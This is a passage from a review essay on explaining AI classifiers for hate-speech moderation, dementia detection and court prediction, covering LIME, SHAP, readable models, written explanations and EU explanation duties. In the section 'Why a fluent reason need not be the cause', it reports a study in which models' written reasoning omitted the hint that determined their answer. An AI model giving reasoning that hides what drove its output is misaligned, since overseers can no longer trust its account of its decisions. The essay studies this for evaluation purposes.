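- The post with its important words labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

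The moderators took about 18 seconds per post. The policy rule did not affect their speed, but the labels saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either condition.

In each condition, 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% came with a wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy didn't fall significantly on either set of posts, so wrong explanations don't seem to have misled them. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations sometimes persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about a post. Experience may explain the difference, as it may for the doctors in the skin study. But crowdworkers also change their minds over time without new information, so the explanations may not have caused all the changes.

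The moderators' preferences largely matched their speed in this experiment, since 84% preferred the labels. But only 36% became significantly faster with labels, and 12% became slower. Those who became slower had all seen the labelled posts first, when they were still getting used to the material.

The researchers made the labels by editing human annotations, because the best available model was too inaccurate to produce them. The labels also showed what role each phrase played, which a LIME or SHAP score doesn't. With a chart that gave high scores to "immigrants" and "parasites", the moderator would still have to work out who was attacking whom. The experiment therefore shows that good explanations can save time, but not that LIME or SHAP would.

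Studies with lawyers have tested whether explanations look right to them. *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective* (Górski and Ramakrishna, 2021) used LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for neural networks, to explain how a classifier sorted legal texts. Legal professionals then judged how accurate the explanations were, so their ratings measure plausibility.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, also tested faithfulness. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods to pick out the passages behind its predictions. One method chooses among several ways of scoring words, including LIME. For ten cases in which the court had found a violation, a legal expert also picked out the passages that supported the outcome. A second expert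 then judged whether each set of passages supported a violation and was sufficient to establish one.

The extracted passages did well on deletion tests but differed substantially from the legal experts' reasons. Namazov and colleagues present this as disagreement with the extraction methods, but if the passages are faithful, the experts may instead disagree with the classifier. The explanations would then be useful, because they would show that the classifier predicts violations for reasons a lawyer would reject. Ten cases and one final judge are too few to settle this, especially as people often disagree about which passages matter.

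Neither study measured whether explanations helped lawyers predict outcomes or advise clients. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that technical explanations often obscure the reasons for a decision and give consumers little they can act on. He also cites a survey of legal practice in which the effectiveness of AI tools mattered more than explanations, and argues that organisations have much less reason to provide explanations when the law doesn't require them.

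## What the law asks of an explanation

Researchers who use LIME or SHAP often say the law requires explanations. In their review of dementia detection from speech, Shankar and colleagues write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, "explicitly mandates explainability for automated decision-making systems". They add that the EU's medical-device regulation and guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stress the need for explainable decisions.

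The claim about the GDPR is partly right, because people do have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But none of these laws requires LIME, SHAP or any other particular method. Several of the duties also concern a decision about a person, whereas LIME and SHAP explain a model's output. The main EU duties are:

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it has to cover | Applies from |
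|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | How the system used their data to reach the result | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |
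| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | How to interpret and use the output | December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A user whose post a platform removes or restricts | The facts, the rule broken, any use of automation and how to appeal | February 2024 |
| Medical Device Regulation | Clinicians and other users of the device | Its purpose, performance and risks | May 2021 |

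### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. A decision that uses health data also needs either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

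For decisions of this kind, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, part of the law's introduction, which isn't binding by itself. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. (Wachter and Mittelstadt later developed Rule of Thumb with Rawal and colleagues.)

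In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that there is a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

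An expert advising the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. It must also show her which of her personal data the agency used, however complicated the system is.

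An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

They also suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. LIME and SHAP don't provide this. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores don't reliably show what happens when one input changes. The agency would do better to change the data and run the model again.

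The GDPR duty is narrower than Shankar and colleagues suggest. If a doctor weighs a classifier's output with other evidence before making a diagnosis, the decision isn't solely automated. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. That case concerned contracts, but the same reasoning might apply to a clinic that refers every patient above a certain score, even if a doctor signs each letter.

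The GDPR's wording may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the conditions in Article 22.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide this explanation. The developer has to give the deployer the information it needs to answer, according to an unofficial guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*.

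Of the three tasks, only legal prediction clearly falls under Article 86, and only when a court uses it. The article applies to most systems in Annex III, one of the Act's two lists of high-risk uses. Annex III includes software that helps a court apply the law to the facts of a case, but not software that helps a lawyer advise a client or software that moderates hate speech. Software that detects dementia will usually be high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason.

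The date when the right takes effect is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and until they apply, a deployer can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

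The transitional rules support that argument. When the postponed rules begin, most of the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Article 86 might therefore never apply to an unchanged system. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply, so a court using a 2026 system might not owe anyone an explanation under this article before then. This is the most natural reading of the text, but courts may read it differently.

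The Act also gives regulators access to information about high-risk systems. Rawal and colleagues point out that authorities can normally examine a system's datasets but can't run it on new inputs, which LIME and SHAP require. They present this as an advantage of Rule of Thumb, which needs only existing outputs. Their argument is weaker for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, because the 2026 amendment lets the office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems".

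### Removed posts under the Digital Services Act

A platform that removes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's own rules must send the user a statement of reasons. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the statement has to include:

- what the platform did to the post, and for how long
- the facts it relied on
- the law or platform rule it applied, and why the post broke it
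- whether it used automated means to find the post or to make the decision
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The platform must provide this statement even if no software was involved. If a classifier flagged the post, the platform must disclose that it used automation, but the article doesn't require it to explain how the classifier reached its score. The statement must still be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. On most platforms, users then have at least six months to complain, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint.

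### Medical devices in the EU and the US

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show that their software is reliable and performs as intended. They also have to tell users what it is for, how well it performs and what risks remain. The regulation doesn't require the software to explain each result.

The AI Act will add a duty closer to what Shankar and colleagues describe. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. The system's instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". The consultancy EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* puts medical devices in the group with the later starting date, so for them this duty begins in August 2028. The European Commission could narrow the duty before then, because the 2026 amendment allows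 it to limit such requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

The United States has no general rule that a medical device must explain its individual outputs. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles under which transparency includes a device's logic "when available".

In the US, an explanation can help software avoid device regulation. Since 2016, a statute has exempted some software that advises clinicians if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a brain-scan classifier can't qualify, however good its heatmaps are. A classifier that uses memory scores and age might qualify, but a SHAP chart alone would be a weak basis for review. A doctor could see from it that the memory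 score added 0.25 to the probability, but couldn't check whether it should have.

The closest thing to an official endorsement of LIME and SHAP comes from the European Medicines Agency, which, according to Rawal and colleagues, recommends explainability measures such as these for reviewing and monitoring black-box models. The recommendation is in a 2024 reflection paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. The paper is guidance and doesn't govern diagnostic devices.

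### Would a list of scores be enough?

The case for using attributions is strongest for a model with a few named inputs, such as a credit score. A SHAP chart can show which personal data the model used, which is part of what the Court of Justice requires, and it is much shorter than a formula. The Austrian court had asked whether CK should learn how much each input influenced her rating. A chart might also give her grounds to challenge the rating. If her address had a large negative score, she could ask why her neighbourhood lowered her rating.

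This only works with a suitable version of SHAP, because the conditional version can give a score to data that the model never used. Even a suitable version does not show the whole procedure "actually applied". A lender's procedure includes the cut-off below which it refuses people and any check by an employee, and a chart of the model's inputs shows neither.

The agency would also choose the reference group, and that choice can change the sign of a score. It could calculate two charts correctly and send the one that suited it. CK had already received information that didn't match her real assessment, and she couldn't have noticed the mismatch from a chart alone.

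Attributions can therefore be part of a lawful explanation, but someone has to add the rest. How much is missing depends on the decision.

Suppose a court in an EU country uses a classifier to choose which appeals get a full hearing, and Article 86 applies. The court refuses a hearing to a sole trader who, in a case like the Indian leather company's, paid a retiring manager a gratuity and wants to deduct it from her taxable income. SHAP shows that "gratuity" and "retiring" lowered her predicted chance of success. She has a letter promising the manager the money, which could matter a great deal if the deduction depends on whether he expected it. She can't learn from the list of words that this question arose, or whether a judge considered it.

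To meet Article 86, the court would have to explain to her the classifier's role and why the court refused the hearing. The scores would be more useful if they showed that the classifier relied on a bad cue, such as the name of the lower court, because she could then object to its use. The European Convention on Human Rights separately requires courts to give reasons for their judgments, and a statistical cue isn't a legal reason.

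Suppose a classifier gives a 72-year-old woman a 0.70 probability of dementia, compared with an average of 0.30. Her memory score accounts for 0.25 of the difference, the size of her hippocampus for 0.12 and her age for 0.03. If a doctor weighs this result along with an interview and other tests, she probably has no right to an explanation of the classifier under Article 22 or Article 86. She can still ask for her personal data, which should include the 0.70, since the Court of Justice treated CK's credit profile as personal data.

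If the clinic automatically refers everyone who scores above 0.50 for a brain scan and turns everyone else away, the GDPR duty probably applies to those it turns away. The chart would show these patients which measurements counted, but the clinic would also have to tell them about the cut-off. It could then rerun the model to show, for example, that a memory score two points lower would have led to a referral. A patient who had done unusually well because they had taken the same test a month earlier could then ask to take a different version.

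A chart of word scores is least adequate as a legal explanation when a platform removes a post. Suppose a user quotes an insult she received, which calls her ethnic group "filthy", and the platform removes her post. SHAP gives 0.40 to the group's name and 0.40 to "filthy". The Digital Services Act requires the platform to identify the rule and explain why her post broke it. For example, the platform could tell her that the post called an ethnic group "filthy", that its rules ban dehumanising language, that software removed the post without human review, and how to complain.

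She could answer that she was reporting abuse, and ask a person to read the whole post. The two scores contain no rule for her to dispute. She can't even tell from them whether she could repost the message without the word "filthy", because they don't show whether it takes both words for the classifier to label the post hate speech.

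## Readable models and written explanations as alternatives

The user whose post the platform removed couldn't do much with two word scores, because they gave her no rule to dispute. Researchers have also tried giving people reasons by building models that people can read directly, or by having a language model write its reasons in sentences.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the black box did would be just as good a model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the reader can't tell which.

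Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, very different models often perform about equally well, so at least one of the accurate ones is probably readable. Her main example is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 pieces of information.

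Reading a model can expose a fault quickly. Samanta's logistic regression for dementia gave weight to "tell going", which probably came from the interviewer. A decision tree whose first split was whether the Clinical Dementia Rating was above 0 would immediately reveal the label leakage. But a readable model can still mislead people about the world. The model that subtracted the normal marker level for a patient's sex was a formula with two inputs, yet a doctor could have concluded from it that women were at higher risk.

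The usual reply to Rudin is that her argument works for data in tables but not for text or images, where single words and pixels mean little by themselves. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, tested many classifiers on five collections of hateful comments, trolling and counter speech. Logistic regression on conventional word features had an average F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.71 for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on the same comments. The readable model did much worse, but partly because of its inputs. A simple model might do much better if another system first turned each comment into meaningful measurements.

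### Ten questions about a post

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) gets those measurements by asking a language model ten yes-or-no questions about each post. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people, threatens harm or calls for violence. Another is whether the author endorses the message or is quoting, reporting or mocking it. Each question goes to the model separately, so one answer can't influence the next. A small decision tree, trained on labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a decision.

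The user who quoted an insult could dispute the model's answer that she endorsed it, if the tree had removed her post for that reason. A tree can also represent a rule that requires two conditions to hold together, which LIME and SHAP scores can't show.

The table compares the checklist, whose questions Gemma 3 27B answered, to two models trained directly on the posts. Each figure is the chance that a model ranks a hateful post above a non-hateful one.

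| Training data | Test data | Checklist | Gemma 3 27B, trained on posts | BERT, trained on posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Same collection | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.869 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Four others | 0.870 | 0.889 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain | Same collection | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.866 |
| HateXplain | Four others | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.688 |
| Stormfront (a white-supremacist forum) | Same collection | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.845 |
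| Stormfront | Four others | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.665 |

The checklist lost some accuracy on familiar data but did far better than BERT on unfamiliar data. It also beat asking Gemma directly whether a post was hateful. On HateXplain, checklists trained on other collections scored 0.802, while Gemma's direct answers scored 0.605.

Girón and colleagues also conclude that the checklist is more robust than training a large model on the posts. They base this mainly on the score on new data divided by the score on familiar data, a ratio that rises when a model does worse on familiar data. The highest average ratio in their results, 194%, belongs to a model that scored 0.149 on HateXplain and an average of 0.288 elsewhere, both far worse than guessing. On new data alone, the checklist scored higher than the same language model trained on the posts in only 8 of 24 comparisons.

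These figures measure performance on the final decision, not on the ten answers. To check the answers, people would have to answer the same questions for a sample of posts. In one published example that shows why this matters, a post's author uses a form of the n-word and calls the people it refers to dirty. The model answered that the word was a slur and that the author endorsed it, so the tree classified the post as hateful. The dataset's label was "not hateful", which Girón and colleagues call a clear mistake by the annotators.

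But Mathew and colleagues noted that some African Americans use this word in everyday conversation, so the annotators may have been right. The checklist doesn't settle the question, but a moderator can use it to see which answer to check.

Some answers also reflect less reasoning than they appear to. When the model refuses to answer or replies in the wrong format, the software records "yes" or "no", whichever the model rates as the more probable next word. The tree's path through the questions can also be odd. It classified a sexual threat against one person as "not hateful", with a confidence of only 0.52, after five questions. None of them covered whether the post targeted a protected group, which should have decided the classification.

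### Adjectives as a bottleneck

A **concept bottleneck model** has to base its decision on a list of named concepts. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues use adjectives such as "sexist", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory", chosen with social scientists. They ask the language model Llama 3.1 whether each adjective describes the comment, and record the probability that its reply begins with "yes". If $v$ is the list of these probabilities, the next step is

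$$z = \sigma(Wv) \odot v$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This scales down each adjective's probability by an amount that depends on all the others. A small neural network turns $z$ into a decision, and the explanation lists the adjectives with the largest values in $z$.

| Classifier | Average F1 over five collections |
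|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word features | 0.514 |
| Logistic regression on adjective scores | 0.670 |
| Concept bottleneck network on adjective scores | 0.685 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large on the text | 0.713 |

Giving the simple model better inputs restored most of the accuracy. This supports Rudin's argument, although the new inputs come from a black box.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues exaggerate when they call their network fully transparent, because a large value in $z$ shows that an adjective reached the last step but not whether it counted for or against the decision. In their three worked examples, "exclusionary" is among the top ten adjectives for a hateful comment, a neutral one and a piece of counter speech. The plain logistic regression would be easier to read, because each adjective would have one weight per class, and its accuracy is only 0.015 lower.

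The adjective scores themselves are also open to doubt. In the hateful example, the comment was a personal insult using a slur for disabled people, but the top adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the post it was replying to. Giving Llama a definition of each adjective also changed the scores a good deal. The correlation between scores with and without definitions was only 0.63 on one collection and 0.59 on another, so a reader can't be sure that the model's score for "impious" reflects the word's dictionary meaning.

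In a further test, GPT-4o wrote a new list of adjectives. The new list covered only 23.8% of the experts' list, even counting synonyms, but F1 fell by just 0.003 on one collection and 0.019 on another. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will transfer easily to new subjects. It also suggests that the particular concepts matter little. If a hundred or so loosely related adjectives can encode a comment well enough to classify it, the ones at the top of the list may reflect something else in the text.

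Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated the top five adjectives for examples of counter speech. They judged 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. They judged 62% relevant for replies that used facts, but only 25% for replies that asked a question. These ratings measure plausibility, as ratings of a LIME chart would.

### Written explanations for dementia and court cases

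*AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (Xu, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) combines readable inputs with written reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used transcripts of people describing the Cookie Theft picture to score seven abilities from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe), including how clearly the speaker used pronouns and whether they mentioned what the characters were thinking. For each score, it wrote a reason and quoted the transcript.

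A boosted-tree classifier trained on the seven scores was 85% accurate on the ADReSS test speakers. It classified about one fewer of the 48 speakers correctly than BERT, for which Ilias and Askounis reported 87.5% accuracy, so using readable inputs reduced accuracy very little. However, the scores were only moderately repeatable. For people who came twice and kept the same diagnosis, agreement between visits was between 0.41 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues also applied SHAP to the classifier, but this explains only how the classifier used Claude's scores, not how Claude arrived at them.

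Eight speech-language pathologists then read Claude's explanations for ten speakers and rated their agreement at 3.99 out of 5 on average. They had already seen each speaker's diagnosis and memory-test score, so they were judging whether the explanation fitted a known answer. Agreement averaged 4.3 for the four healthy speakers and 3.8 for the six patients. It was lowest, at 3.25, for a patient with fairly mild symptoms, the kind of case where a doctor would most want help.

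The pathologists' objections were more informative than their ratings. Claude had treated informal speech such as "outta" and "hafta" as a sign of impairment. It had also marked people down for not mentioning the characters' thoughts, although this was not in the instructions. Healthy speakers averaged 1.48 on that scale, halfway between "mild" and "moderate". The pathologists would have found much less to object to in a SHAP bar labelled "mental state language".

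Researchers in India have built several models that predict the outcome of an appeal and write reasons for it. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 on Indian judgments and on explanations by legal experts. The model was 76% accurate on one test collection, compared with 78% for a conventional classifier that gives no reasons.

The expert ratings look less encouraging when compared with the accuracy of the predictions. These figures are for a second collection of 54 cases. A rating of 5 means an explanation was better than the expert's own.

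| Model | Correct predictions | Expert rating of explanations, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without legal training | 43% | 3.65 |
| INLegalLlama | 72% | 3.67 |

Llama 2 predicted outcomes worse than a coin toss, but experts rated its explanations almost as highly. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* reports that the prompts included "a gold standard prediction label", which may explain the ratings. If the test prompts for explanations also contained the correct outcome, the experts were rating how well a model could justify a result it had been given. Either way, a good rating is weak evidence that the model can predict outcomes.

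Later Indian studies also rely on ratings. *NyayaRAG* (2025) uses scores from legal professionals and from a GPT-4-based evaluator. For *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four models on qualities such as clarity and usefulness. Advocates can judge whether an argument is sound, but they cannot tell whether the model based its prediction on it.

### Why a fluent reason need not be the cause

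A language model writes one token at a time, so if it gives its answer first, the reasons that follow can't have caused that answer. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the answer, but something else in the prompt or in its training may have determined it. For example, a model might recognise a well-known appeal from its training data, predict the outcome from memory, and then write a sensible argument from the facts.

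Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving the supposed answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may differ, but the result shows that a written argument can look complete and still leave out the deciding factor.

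Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose a score for written explanations of hate-speech decisions. It is the average of four parts:

- **Conclusion.** The explanation clearly states whether the post is hateful.
- **Quotation.** Hiding the words it quotes changes the model's output.
- **Target.** It names a protected group.
- **Consistency.** The verdict fits the quotation and target scores.

Only the quotation part directly tests what the prediction depends on, much as comprehensiveness does. On HateCheck, a set of posts written to test classifiers, Mistral-7B was 85% accurate but averaged only 0.16 for quotation, so its predictions often depended little on the words it quoted. LLaMA-8B was 93% accurate and averaged 0.75.

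The combined score can hide this failure. In one test, Hu and Lee altered an explanation to quote a phrase that wasn't in the post, and it still scored 0.5. The quotation part is also too lenient when the verdict is "not hateful", because it then gives a high score if hiding the quoted words changes nothing, so almost any irrelevant quotation would pass. GPT-4o had its best quotation score, 0.85, on a collection where its F1 was only 0.32, perhaps because it classified many hateful posts as not hateful.

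Three annotators largely agreed with the automatic scores for quotation and target. But they judged whether a quotation had influenced the prediction by reading the explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell this from an explanation. When GPT-4o disagreed with the dataset's label, the annotators sided with GPT-4o 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% of the time otherwise. Good explanations may have helped the annotators notice mistaken labels, but they may also have persuaded them, as written explanations persuaded people in the skin-cancer experiment.

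Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of explanation in *X-MuTeST*. They trained classifiers for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English. They scored each word by comparing the classifier's output for the whole post with its output for that word alone and for short phrases containing it. They then added any words that a different model, Llama 3.1, identified as hateful.

For Telugu, the combined list overlapped more with human rationales than the best list without Llama's words (token F1 of 0.62 versus 0.58). Some of this gain may come from an extra stage of training. The added words are a problem for faithfulness, because Llama had no access to the classifier's workings and might choose a word the classifier ignored. A moderator couldn't tell from the combined list which words came from which model.

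### The cost of explaining a model behind a paid interface

Many of the strongest language models are available only through a paid interface. LIME and SHAP could in principle explain these models too, because they need no access to a model's workings. But LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of a text by default, SHAP's partition explainer makes about 500, and the user pays to run the model on each copy.

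If a provider charges $3 per million input tokens, a single prediction on a 4,000-token court judgment costs about one cent. LIME's 5,000 copies of the judgment keep half the words on average, so one explanation uses 10 million tokens and costs $30. SHAP would cost up to $6. A short post is cheaper to explain, but the user also pays for the instructions sent with every copy. With 200 tokens of instructions and about 20 of text in each copy, LIME would cost about $3.30 per post. Models that write out their reasoning before answering cost more, because the user also pays for the reasoning.

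Another obstacle is that LIME and SHAP work best when the model returns a probability, but some interfaces return only text. Rehman and colleagues couldn't calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for GPT-4o and two other prompted models for this reason, and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues chose open models partly to get probabilities. If the model returns only "yes" or "no", a small change in its confidence can't be seen unless the answer changes. Asking each question ten times would give a rough probability, but would raise the cost of the LIME explanation from $30 to $300.

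Users can reduce the number of copies, but then the scores become less reliable. Rule of Thumb avoids extra queries by using outputs the model has already given. The readable alternatives also need queries, ten per post for the checklist and one per adjective for the adjective model.

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can often check without any of these methods. To find out whether a prediction depends on the name of the lower court, they can change the name and query the model again, which costs about one more cent. Hiding the passage that a written explanation quotes also takes one more query. LIME and SHAP are more likely to be worth their cost when nobody knows which cue to look for.
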